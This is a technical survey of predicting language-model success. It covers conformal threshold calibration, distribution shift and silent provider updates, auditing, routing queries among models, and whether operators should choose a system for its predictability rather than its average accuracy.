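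Geifman and El-Yaniv used a binary search, which tries only about log₂(m) thresholds on m records, and divided δ by that number. They applied it to an image classifier with 93.5% accuracy, using about 5,000 graded images, a target error rate of 1% and a confidence of 99.9%. The chosen threshold accepted 79% of new images, with an error rate of 0.92%. (The search uses earlier results to pick the next threshold, so this correction may be slightly too lenient.)

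*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers another kind of guarantee, for losses that can only grow as the threshold becomes laxer. One such loss is the share of all inputs, including rejected ones, that the operator accepts and the model then fails. With n graded inputs, the operator picks the laxest threshold at which

(accepted failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

With 999 graded inputs and a target failure rate of 2% over all inputs, the operator can accept at most 19 failures. If the operator accepts half of all inputs, that 2% means a 4% failure rate among the accepted ones. The guarantee is an average over the sets of graded records the operator might have drawn, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so it doesn't give 95% confidence in the particular threshold they chose.

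The error rate among accepted inputs doesn't fit this method, because it falls whenever a newly accepted input succeeds. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where choosing the loosest threshold that looks safe misses the target. Its remedy starts from a threshold certified on separate records and loosens it by a limited number of records. In the paper's experiments, this accepted more inputs than the starting threshold, but the gain was small when that threshold was only just safe.

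### How the guarantee breaks

All these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the graded ones, that the system hasn't changed, and that the grading is correct.

A change in what users ask can push the error rate among accepted questions above the limit, even if no kind of question gets harder. Suppose the error rate is 2% for accepted easy questions and 10% for accepted hard ones. The overall rate is 3.6% if 80% of accepted questions are easy, but 6% if only half are.

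Salem, Pontes and colleagues found in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) that a single threshold exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of questions. They then set a separate threshold for each group of questions, defined by subject and difficulty, and divided δ by the number of groups. On one science benchmark, two of their three models had no violations in 500 trials, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. Dividing δ this way accounts for the number of groups but not for the 100 thresholds tried in each, so the formal guarantee may be weaker than stated.

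A larger change can make a threshold useless. When Kotte applied thresholds from one dataset to another where the model's error rate was above the target, the thresholds failed to meet the target in 14 of 16 cases.

Users may also rewrite a rejected query until the assessor accepts it. Suppose an operator accepts 700 of 1,000 queries with a 4% error rate, and the model would fail half of the other 300. If each rewrite has a 10% chance of passing, five rewrites per query get 41% of the rejected queries through. That adds about 123 accepted queries and 61 errors, which raises the error rate to about 11%. Some rewrites will help the model by making the question clearer, so the operator should log repeated attempts and grade them separately.

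### Changes to the deployed system

The provider can change the system without changing its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name, from version drift, where the model stays the same but its infrastructure, filters or default settings change.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. Five documented a way to request a fixed version of a model, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the system being served was the one in the provider's published evaluations. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" available while moving it through several versions of its model.

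A filter placed in front of a model can change its measured success. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company brought Claude Fable 5 back on July 1, 2026 with a new cybersecurity classifier in front of it. The classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, and sent flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the results with those from June. Mercor, which makes the benchmarks, measured these success rates:

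| Tasks | June | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging from production data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Software integration | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Professional-services work | 43.6% | 43.3% |

An assessor trained on the June results would have been far too optimistic about debugging and nearly right about the rest. Recalibrating it on all the software tasks together would not have fixed this, because lowering every prediction by the average drop of about 11 points would have left predictions about nine points too high for debugging and about nine points too low for integration.

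Measured success also depends on how the operator counts blocked requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports tests of the June version by the evaluation company Vals AI. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.2% when the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions and 55.6% when each refusal counted as a failure. An assessor's records should treat refusals the same way the operator's software does. The fallback model can also change, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* later names Opus 5 as the fallback.

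Smaller changes can be hard to notice. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the company's coding product, including a lower default reasoning effort and an instruction to write less. The models served directly to developers were unaffected. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, but a broader set later showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop on one test.

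Operators can check cheaply for some of these changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt to 189 model services every hour for over four months and compared the probabilities of the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services. A year of hourly checks costs about $0.14 per service, but only 23% of the services on one large marketplace provide these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the reply text. Both methods can detect a change, but the operator still has to grade answers to find out whether the success rate changed. A one-letter prompt also probably won't trigger a filter that targets debugging requests.

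### Auditing and recalibrating

The operator should regularly grade the model's answers to a random sample of accepted and rejected inputs. Grading the rejected ones requires running the model on them without showing the user the answer. If the model is an agent that could do damage, these runs should take place in an isolated test environment.

Grading only accepted inputs is cheaper, but it can miss changes in how the model would perform on rejected ones. Suppose an operator accepts 70% of inputs, with a 3% error rate, and the model would fail on 20% of the rest. With the costs used earlier, the average cost per input is 0.7 × 0.03 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51, compared with 0.81 for accepting everything. The provider then improves the model, so that it would fail on only 8% of the rejected inputs. Accepting everything would now cost 0.45, so using the assessor costs the operator an extra 0.06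 per input. An audit of accepted inputs wouldn't reveal this, because their error rate is still 3%.

Accepted inputs also provide no evidence about predictions below the threshold. If the operator raises the threshold after a bad week, later audits of accepted inputs can't show when lowering it again would be safe.

Kotte found a related problem with a method that adjusts its threshold using feedback only from accepted outputs. At every setting tested, the method missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, as did the fixed thresholds. A monitor that received grades for all outputs correctly declined to certify any of the 16 transfers, and still accepted 65% to 97% of outputs in cases where the target was achievable.

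The operator should compare predictions with outcomes separately for each kind of request. If an assessor predicts a 95% chance of success for each of 100 audited inputs, about five should fail. Ten or more would fail by chance about 3% of the time. But if the operator audits 20 kinds of request this way, there is a 43% chance that at least one will reach ten failures by luck, so it makes sense to grade another sample before changing anything.

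If the assessor still ranks inputs well within each kind of request, recalibration should be enough. Salem and colleagues restored their error limits this way after changing the prompt. A threshold from Chow's rule can stay at 0.9 after recalibration, because the costs haven't changed. A threshold chosen to guarantee an error rate has to pass its test again, on records that were graded after the change and weren't used for recalibration.

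The operator can also use the costs to decide when to retrain the assessor. If using the recalibrated assessor has a higher average cost per input than either accepting everything or rejecting everything, the assessor needs new training records or better inputs. In the meantime, the operator can use the lower-cost of those two policies for the affected kind of request.

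## Routing queries among several models

When one model will probably fail on a query, an operator with several models can send the query to another that may be able to answer it, instead of rejecting it. A router chooses a model for each query, usually by weighing each model's chance of success against its cost.

### The routing rule

Let v be the value of a correct answer, pₘ the predicted chance that model m answers correctly, and cₘ the cost of running it. If a wrong answer is worth nothing, using model m is worth v × pₘ on average, minus the cost. The router should therefore choose the model with the largest

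v × pₘ − cₘ

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a small model costs 0.01 per query and a large one costs 0.15. Here are two queries:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| First query | 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69 | 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 |
| Second query | 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94 | 0.97 − 0.15 = 0.82 |

The first query should go to the large model and the second to the small one, although the large model is more likely to succeed on both. The large model costs 0.14 more, so if a correct answer is worth 1, its chance of success must be at least 0.14 higher to justify using it. If a correct answer were worth 10, a difference of 0.014 would be enough, and both queries should go to the large model.

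If a wrong answer does harm h, the operator can use v + h in place of v, because a correct answer also avoids the harm. The operator can also include a person among the options, which combines routing with rejection.

The router's choice depends only on the difference between the two predictions. If an assessor is too optimistic about both models by the same amount, the router still chooses correctly. Independent errors are worse. If each prediction is typically off by 0.1, the difference is typically off by 0.14, and the router would send the first query to the wrong model about a third of the time. So an assessor can have a good AUROC for every model and still be a poor basis for routing if it has mostly learned which queries are hard for all of them.

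### Three kinds of router

The first kind of router predicts each model's success and applies the rule. The same predictions still work if a provider changes its prices or the operator decides that correct answers are worth more. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, recommends testing routers in this form because an evaluator can vary the weight on cost and see the whole trade-off.

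The second kind of router directly learns which model to choose, from queries labelled with the model that should have received them. Like the 2012 version of SATzilla, it doesn't estimate whether the chosen model will succeed. It can also learn to pick the same model every time. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest of several models was the right choice for about 79% of the test queries. All three trained routers almost always picked that model, so they chose correctly about 79% of the time. On MMLU, the router got 54% of questions right, compared with about 82% for a perfect choice of model.

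The third kind, a cascade, runs a cheap model first, checks its answer, and runs a more expensive model if the answer looks wrong. Suppose the large model in the example solves everything the small one does. On queries like the first, a cascade with a perfect checker would succeed 90% of the time at an average cost of 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.055. Its value would be 0.845 per query, more than that of either model alone. If the checker instead sent a random 30% of queries to the large model, the success rate would be 76% and the value 0.705, which is worse than always using the large model. Cascades also make users wait longer on hard queries because both models have to run.

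Cascades are older than language models. In 2004, Ferri, Flach and Hernández-Orallo (who later helped to propose assessors) described delegating classifiers, in which one classifier handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a second. FrugalGPT (2023) applied a cascade to language models. Hybrid LLM (2024) used the query alone to choose between a small model and a large one, without running either first. RouteLLM (2024) also chose between a weaker and a stronger model, but learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers. Hu, Bieker and colleagues released more than 405,000 recorded results in RouterBench (2024) so that researchers could compare routers on the same data.

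### Predicting preference

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took learning from preferences much further, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The site's leaderboard gives each model one score averaged over all prompts. Prompt-to-Leaderboard (P2L) produces a separate leaderboard for each prompt, before any model has answered it.

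P2L is a language model whose usual output layer has been replaced with one that gives a score θ for each candidate model. For a prompt z, the predicted chance that people prefer model B's answer to model A's is

P(B beats A) = σ(θ_B(z) − θ_A(z))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory. Frick and colleagues trained versions with up to 7 billion parameters on as many as 1.5 million votes covering 130 models. They then put four routers on Chatbot Arena, each choosing among 34 models. The best one scored 1389, compared with 1364 for the strongest single model it could choose. On the Arena's scale, a lead of 25 points means winning about 54% of the votes between the two.

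Adding 5 to every θ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the scores only compare models and can't show whether any of them will answer correctly. A 60% chance of winning the vote is possible when both models are nearly always right and one writes better, or when both are usually wrong. An operator therefore can't use that 60% as p, the probability of success, in the routing rule.

A router trained on users' votes for the answers they prefer can choose the less accurate model. Suppose model A answers 90% of tax questions correctly and model B 80%, but most voters can't check the answers and prefer B's clearer explanations. The router will send tax questions to B, which lowers accuracy on them by ten percentage points.

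Frick and colleagues partly address this with a version of P2L that also learns from votes that both answers were bad, so its scores carry some information about absolute quality. They also tested P2L on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objectively checkable answers. The 7-billion-parameter router scored 59.3, higher than any single model it could choose. Preferences were therefore a useful guide to correctness on LiveBench, but this one test gives little evidence about questions on which voters are easily misled.

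Their method for keeping to a budget has a separate weakness because, as written, it applies the cost limit to each query, choosing at random between models when the best one is too expensive. In the earlier example, with a limit of 0.08 and using success instead of preference, it would send each query to the large model half the time, for an average success rate of 88%. Sending the first query to the large model and the second to the small one has the same average cost but succeeds 92.5% of the time.

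### Choosing the highest estimate

A router picks the model with the highest predicted chance of success, and the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. Suppose ten models each have a 60% chance of answering a query correctly, and the assessor's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 75%, but the chosen model will succeed only 60% of the time.

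The estimates are still useful if the models really differ. Suppose their true chances also vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will then average about 0.82, and the chosen model's true chance about 0.71. Routing gains 11 percentage points, half of what the estimates promise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula for the overstatement,

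(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where h² is the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences, σ here is the estimates' standard deviation, and κ depends on the number of options (it is 1.54 for ten). Smith and Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

P2L's score of 1389 is probably an example. It was the highest of four routers' scores and came from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which beat two larger versions. Frick and colleagues note that chance could explain its lead over them. But all four routers beat the best single model, so routing seems to have helped.

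An assessor that is calibrated over all queries may still be overconfident on the ones where it ranks a model first. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a similar case, in which a predictor is accurate and calibrated on past data but badly overrates the option it selects. The operator should therefore check the assessor's calibration for each model on held-out queries that the router would send to that model. Newly added models need particular care because predictions based on few records are noisier and so more likely to be highest by mistake.

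### Models that fail together

Routing can't help on a question that every model gets wrong. If two models are each right 80% of the time and fail independently, at least one is right on 96% of questions, so a perfect router would gain 16 percentage points over either model alone. If they fail on the same questions, no router can gain anything.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) describes a test that an operator can run before building a router. If all the models fail on a share β of questions, no router can have an accuracy above 1 − β, so the largest possible gain over the best single model is 1 − β minus that model's accuracy. The operator can estimate this gain from just one set of graded answers per model.

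Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 5.2% of problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. That was more than twice the share predicted from how often pairs of models fail together, so an operator who looked only at pairs would overestimate the room for improvement. (The 5.2% is just 17 problems, so it is a rough estimate.)

With 15 models and a mix of easier benchmarks, the best single model scored 92.3% and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. Chen trained three routers to close some of this 4.4-point gap. A simple router closed about 9% of it, which could easily be chance. A router with a stronger predictor of each model's success scored slightly below the best single model, and one trained to choose a model directly scored much lower. Chen also gave GPT-5-mini a summary of every model's strengths and asked it to choose,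 but it picked the best single model every time. The dataset had only 480 questions, so more training data might have helped.

Asking every model and taking a majority vote is still vulnerable to errors the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

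### How far routers are from perfect

Routing benchmarks compare routers with an *oracle*, an imaginary router that picks a model with a correct recorded answer whenever there is one. The two most useful simple baselines are always using the best single model and using a nearest-neighbour router. The latter finds, say, the 100 past queries most similar to the new one and uses each model's success rate on them as its predicted chance of answering the new query correctly.

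Li found that nearest neighbours did about as well as far more complicated methods. The method averaged 52.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines performance and cost, over ten sets of text queries and models. A graph neural network scored 51.8, and plain linear regression did best at 53.1. The oracle scored 64.9. When the queries came from an unfamiliar dataset, nearest neighbours lost 2.6 points, less than any other method Li tested.

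*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared more routers, 21 on five benchmarks, and reached much the same result. The best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router averaged 76.95% accuracy, compared with 77.01% for the best router, and was within 0.4 points of the best on every benchmark. P2L's method averaged 76.5%, IRT-Router 72.4% and Hybrid LLM 66.1%.

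Eight routers improved by an average of only 1.2 points when Lu, Zhang and colleagues increased the training set from 23,000 queries to 302,000 and fine-tuned a larger text encoder. The routers were still 13.3 points below the oracle, and nearest neighbours with the larger dataset and encoder matched their average.

The routers seem to have learned mainly which models are good overall. On queries that few models could answer, the models that were right varied much more, yet the routers chose the strongest models about as often on these queries as on the rest. These queries accounted for more than half of the gap between the routers and the oracle on every benchmark.

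In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, with 20 small models, the leading routers did about as well as a rule that sends every query in a dataset to the model that does best on that dataset. When at most three of the models could answer a query, two of the leading routers succeeded less than 25% of the time.

Li, Zhang and colleagues got more encouraging results with 13 leading commercial and open models. The best router's average accuracy was up to 4% higher than GPT-5's, the best of any single model, and a router could match GPT-5 at 31.7% lower cost. They chose each router's best setting after measuring the results, which makes these gains look somewhat larger, but they also chose the best single model in hindsight. Several routers failed to beat GPT-5. The automatic router from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models, was 24.7%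 less accurate, though it chose from a different set of models.

Like the virtual best solver in algorithm selection, an oracle gets credit for lucky answers. If ten models each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one will succeed 65% of the time, but a router can't do better than 10%. Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) estimated this effect in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, using 30 answers per question from each of 11 open models. If the models' luck is independent, the effect was 0.4 percentage points on easy mathematics problems, 3.5 on harder ones and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions. Luck therefore explains part of the 10-to-29-point gap to the oracle, but probably not most of it.

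The rest of the gap may be hard to close using the query alone. Lu, Zhang and colleagues suggest giving routers part of a model's attempted answer, which would make routers more like cascades. Probes on a model's activations are another source of information and don't require an answer.

*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 routers, including commercial ones, as their developers supply them, on about 8,400 queries. None matched the oracle's accuracy of 90.9%. On a score that combines accuracy and cost, a version of IRT-Router came first with 67.3. Microsoft's Azure router scored 66.4, GPT-5 62.7 and nearest neighbours 55.8.

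This ranking looks like the reverse of the one in *The Routing Plateau*, but the two are not directly comparable because each router in *RouterArena* chose from its own set of models. The nearest-neighbour router had models from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 2, while IRT-Router could use newer ones such as GPT-4o. *The Routing Plateau* gave every router the same models, so it is the better guide to which routing method works best.

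*RouterArena* also compared each router with the best model available to it. Two routers saved about 35% of the cost while losing less than 2% of the accuracy. The commercial router Not Diamond reached 87% of its best model's accuracy at 171% of the cost, so sending every query to that model would have been cheaper and more accurate. Some routers were also sensitive to small changes in a query's wording, such as typos and paraphrases. Not Diamond chose the same model after such changes only 56% of the time.

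### Routers in products

The best-known router arrived in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. At launch, it sent each query to either GPT-5's reasoning model or its faster, less capable one (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025). Many users disliked the change. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI soon brought back GPT-4o for paying users and said it had fixed faults in the routing.

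In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its $5 plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports, citing WIRED, that these users would default to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short news summary, reports that Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, and that routing had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% but had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because people preferred faster answers.

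If that account is right, the router may have chosen the more accurate model and still made the product worse. The routing rule can allow for this by subtracting a penalty for waiting time, which can differ greatly even between similar models. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimated that two models with about the same accuracy and price took 262 and 32 seconds on the same set of tasks. With a penalty of 0.001 per second, the slower model would lose 0.23 more per query than the faster one, which is more than the large model's entire price in the earlier example.

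Routers for businesses are easier to justify because the operator pays for every query. LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to many providers' models, published figures for its own router covering April to August 2026. The router handled 272,876 requests for $11,736, and the company estimates that its most expensive models would have cost $23,985, a saving of 51%. In a blind comparison of 143 answers, a language model judged the router's answer at least as good as the current model's 88% of the time.

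That leaves about 17 worse answers out of 143, and whether the saving is worth it depends on how much those answers matter. The 51% saving is measured against the most expensive option. Sending every request to one mid-priced model might have saved as much, so a fairer comparison would include that option.

LiteLLM's tests also show a problem that benchmarks of single questions miss. A message such as "now do the same for the second file" gives a router almost no information about the task. For follow-up messages that make sense only in context, agreement was 14% when the router received just the latest message and 78% when it also received the two before it. An assessor trained on separate benchmark questions would have the same difficulty in a conversation.

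## Choosing a system by predictability instead of average accuracy

Some operators can't choose a different model for each query. A carmaker has to put one driving system in each car, and a hospital may have approval for only one diagnostic tool. Operators usually choose the system with the highest average score. Some assessor researchers argue that a system that fails more often can be the better choice if its users can predict when it will fail.

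### The argument

*Predictable artificial intelligence*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023, makes two claims. The weaker one is that if two systems are otherwise equal, the more predictable one is preferable. The six imaginary cars with the same average performance illustrate this, and it is hard to dispute. The stronger claim is that predictability should take priority over performance.

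Zhou and colleagues note that nobody can verify a general-purpose system on every possible input. They argue that this may not be necessary, because a system that works on only some inputs is still useful to someone who knows which ones. They call the conditions under which a system predictably works its validity envelope. If a delivery robot loses a parcel, they care more about whether anyone could have anticipated the failure than whether anyone can explain it afterwards. They also link predictability to other goals, such as oversight and liability, because an overseer who can't tell when a system will go wrong doesn't know when to intervene, and a court deciding liability will ask whether the harm was foreseeable.

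They define a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected loss that any predictor in a chosen family can achieve:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], over all predictors p̂ in the family F

Here v is the outcome, S is a proper score such as the Brier score, and F contains the predictors that someone could build with a given amount of data and computation. Unpredictability therefore depends on F as well as on the system. For example, if a car's failures depend on both bends and fog, they are hard to predict from either condition alone but much easier to predict from both.

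Pacchiardi and colleagues built PredictaBoard around the same argument and illustrate it with two question-answering systems. System A answers 66% of questions correctly and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132 (lower is better), compared with 50% and 0.029 for System B. Always predicting the mean would score 0.224 for A and 0.25 for B. B's assessor is still much better after correcting for this baseline, with a skill score of about 0.88 compared with 0.41 for A's. At error tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%, B has the larger predictably valid region (the share of inputs an operator can accept without exceeding the tolerance).

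B's user still has to reject about half the questions. Kotte's formula for the minimum share of questions an operator must reject implies that they can accept at most b/(1 − t), where b is the success rate and t is the tolerance. For B at a tolerance of 10%, this maximum is 56%.

### What PredictaBoard found

The example only illustrates how models could differ. To test whether real models differ in this way, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained 12 assessors for each of 41 language models, one for each combination of four text representations and three classifiers, which made 492 model-assessor pairs. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro and tested them on another part and, for the 38 models with results there, on the 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench Hard.

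Most of the assessors performed close to the baselines. The best had an AUROC near 0.7 and a Winkler's score near 0.15, where 0 means no better than always predicting the model's average. None of the four text representations was consistently the best.

The most accurate model, a version of GPT-4o, answered about 75% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. The best pairs of model and assessor had fairly large regions when the operator required 80% accuracy, which is not much more than GPT-4o achieved with no questions rejected. The regions shrank drastically at 90%, and above 95% they were close to zero for every pair. A perfect assessor for GPT-4o could have kept 83% of the questions at 90% required accuracy and about three quarters at 99%, so the models' average accuracy explains little of the drop. The assessors either missed patterns in the failures or had none to find.

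The ranking of the pairs also changed with the required accuracy. In one comparison, one pair had the larger region at 80% and the other had the larger region at 90%. An operator who chose by the 80% figures and then raised the requirement to 90% would have had the pair with the smaller region. The best pairs on BIG-Bench Hard were different, and their regions were smaller.

These results support measuring predictability, but they give little reason to choose a much weaker model. All of the best pairs on MMLU-Pro included a model from the top quarter by accuracy. AUROC was also high only for accurate models, although it doesn't reward accuracy directly. For the weak models, no assessor beat the constant prediction on Winkler's score, and the richest text representation did worst, probably because it overfitted.

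Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the weak models are intrinsically hard to predict. Guessing may be part of the reason. A weak model that guesses among ten options will be right about a tenth of the time, and no assessor can predict which guesses will be right. Weak models might look more predictable on open-ended questions, where guesses rarely succeed.

### How well people predict

Many users have no assessor and rely on their own judgement of what a model can do. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) tested this judgement with an online game. Players read a question and estimated the probability that the launch version of GPT-4 would answer it correctly. The tasks ranged from naming a capital city to choosing the best move in tic-tac-toe.

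The players predicted badly. Answering 50% every time would have given a log loss of 0.69. On Carlini's results page, the players' average loss was higher than that on 26 of the 28 questions, and the mean over all of them was 1.40. On the tic-tac-toe move, their average loss was 2.2, about the same as giving the actual outcome a probability of 11%.

Pacchiardi and colleagues say that people did marginally better than guessing in the same game. Both descriptions could be right. A player who guessed correctly on 55% of the questions but was always 95% certain would have a log loss of about 1.38. The players' main problem may therefore have been overconfidence. The questions were also harder to predict than ordinary ones, because Carlini invited readers to send in questions that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses.

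Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form such expectations. Respondents estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, but the changes they did make followed a pattern. After training on the judgements, a small language model called BERT predicted whether an estimate would change with an AUROC of 0.81.

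Vafa and colleagues also proved that a better model can do worse once people choose what to use it for. Suppose that one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly limits the first model to arithmetic, where it makes no mistakes. The user then sees the second model solve hard problems and trusts it with all three subjects. If the subjects are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong, although it can do everything the first model can. The proof shows that this can happen for any such pair of imperfect models, but not how often. A user with a good assessor could avoid the loss by not using the second model for single-variable calculus.

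They then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to compare eight language models. When users would rely on a model once they were 50% confident in it, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569. At a 99% threshold it was the worst of the eight, scoring 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

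This second result is weaker than it sounds. The score is divided by its highest possible value, and at the 99% threshold a failure counts 99 times as much as a success, so the score is roughly the average doubt people would have had about the questions the model failed, regardless of how many it failed. For all eight models, people would have put the chance of success on these questions at a little over 60%. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is 0.013, from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it could easily be due to chance. The scores suggest that people would be about equally overconfident about the failures of all eight models, but GPT-4 would have had fewer failures.

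In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text transformation. The models failed more often on questions that people consider hard, so human difficulty predicted success. But the larger models improved mainly on the harder questions and kept making mistakes on easy ones. The main exception was GPT-4 on science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. On most of the other tasks, users could not avoid errors by asking only easy questions.

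People also couldn't reliably catch errors by checking the answers. When earlier models failed, they often gave no usable answer, while later ones usually gave a plausible wrong one. In a second experiment, participants judged the models' answers and accepted wrong ones too often on nearly everything except easy additions and many of the anagrams. The study left out models that use tools or reason at length, as most leading models now do, so these particular failures are probably out of date.

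### Evidence from newer systems

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, found that models fail in patterns that can be taught. Users who learned these patterns got better at anticipating errors, but the usual measure, the joint accuracy of person and model, didn't show the benefit.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people avoid systems that fail in unexpected places. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either all among the simplest diagrams or all among the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23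 cents when the tool had failed on easy diagrams and 25 cents when it had failed on hard ones, not a significant difference.

Both patterns were easy to notice, which may explain the result. Anthis and colleagues distinguish between a tool that fits people's expectations and one whose limits are clear. People know what a calculator can do, even though it is nothing like a person. Similarly, an assessor can predict failures on easy tasks as readily as on hard ones, as long as the failures follow a pattern.

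Neither study measured how well people predict the success of the leading models of 2026. The best evidence about those models is on how well they judge their own success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded.

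Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Reasoning models' remaining failures may be harder to detect, as the probe results on GPT-OSS-20B suggested. The confidence ratings were given after the work was done, so they are weak evidence of how well an outside assessor could have predicted the results beforehand.

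Some apparent unpredictability came from errors in the benchmark. Of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, 24 contained errors. When Rabanser and colleagues left these tasks out, predictability improved more clearly than any other aspect of reliability.

### A system that always fails

A system that never succeeds is perfectly predictable, because an assessor that always predicts failure for it has a Brier score of 0. Anyone who chose by predictability alone could therefore choose a useless system.

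Zhou and colleagues suggest looking for systems on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no rival beats on both accuracy and predictability. Their example comes from a competition in which AI agents looked for rewards in a simulated environment. An agent called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable, and they suggest that Juohmaru could be preferable. But if these were the only two agents, both would be on the frontier, so the frontier wouldn't show which one to choose. A weaker agent may also be easier to predict just because it fails so often.

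The predictably valid region handles this problem better, because a system that always fails has a region of size zero. But using it changes the argument, because the operator no longer puts predictability ahead of performance and values it only for making more of the system's successes safe to use. This version of the argument seems more defensible to us.

### A better assessor can change the ranking

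The region depends on both the system and the assessor, so changing the assessor can change the region even if the system stays the same. Suppose that system A answers 80% of questions correctly and fails only on those with a false premise, while system B answers 60% correctly and fails only on long ones. If the assessor uses only length and the operator tolerates a 5% error rate, B's region is 63%. If length is unrelated to false premises, rejecting questions by length leaves A's error rate at 20%, so its region is zero. An assessor that could also detect false premises would raise A's region to 84%, making A the better choice.

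Real assessors make a difference too. GPT-4o's accuracy after rejection varied substantially with which of the 12 assessors Pacchiardi and colleagues used.

If the decision is easy to reverse, an operator can reasonably choose a system based on the assessors that exist now. A hospital that will keep a system for five years should also consider how much a better assessor could help, which it can estimate roughly by running the system on the same questions several times. If the system fails on the same questions every time, its failures have a cause that someone may learn to detect. If it fails on different questions each time, no assessor that uses only the question can do much better than the current ones.

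An assessor's predictions can also get worse when users ask new kinds of questions, as happened on BIG-Bench Hard. A system chosen for its predictability could then lose that advantage and still be less accurate than the alternatives.

### When higher accuracy is enough

If a system's error rate is already within the tolerance, the operator can accept every input, so no other system can let the operator accept more at that tolerance. A more accurate system may also let the operator accept more inputs at every tolerance, in which case there is no trade-off between accuracy and predictability.

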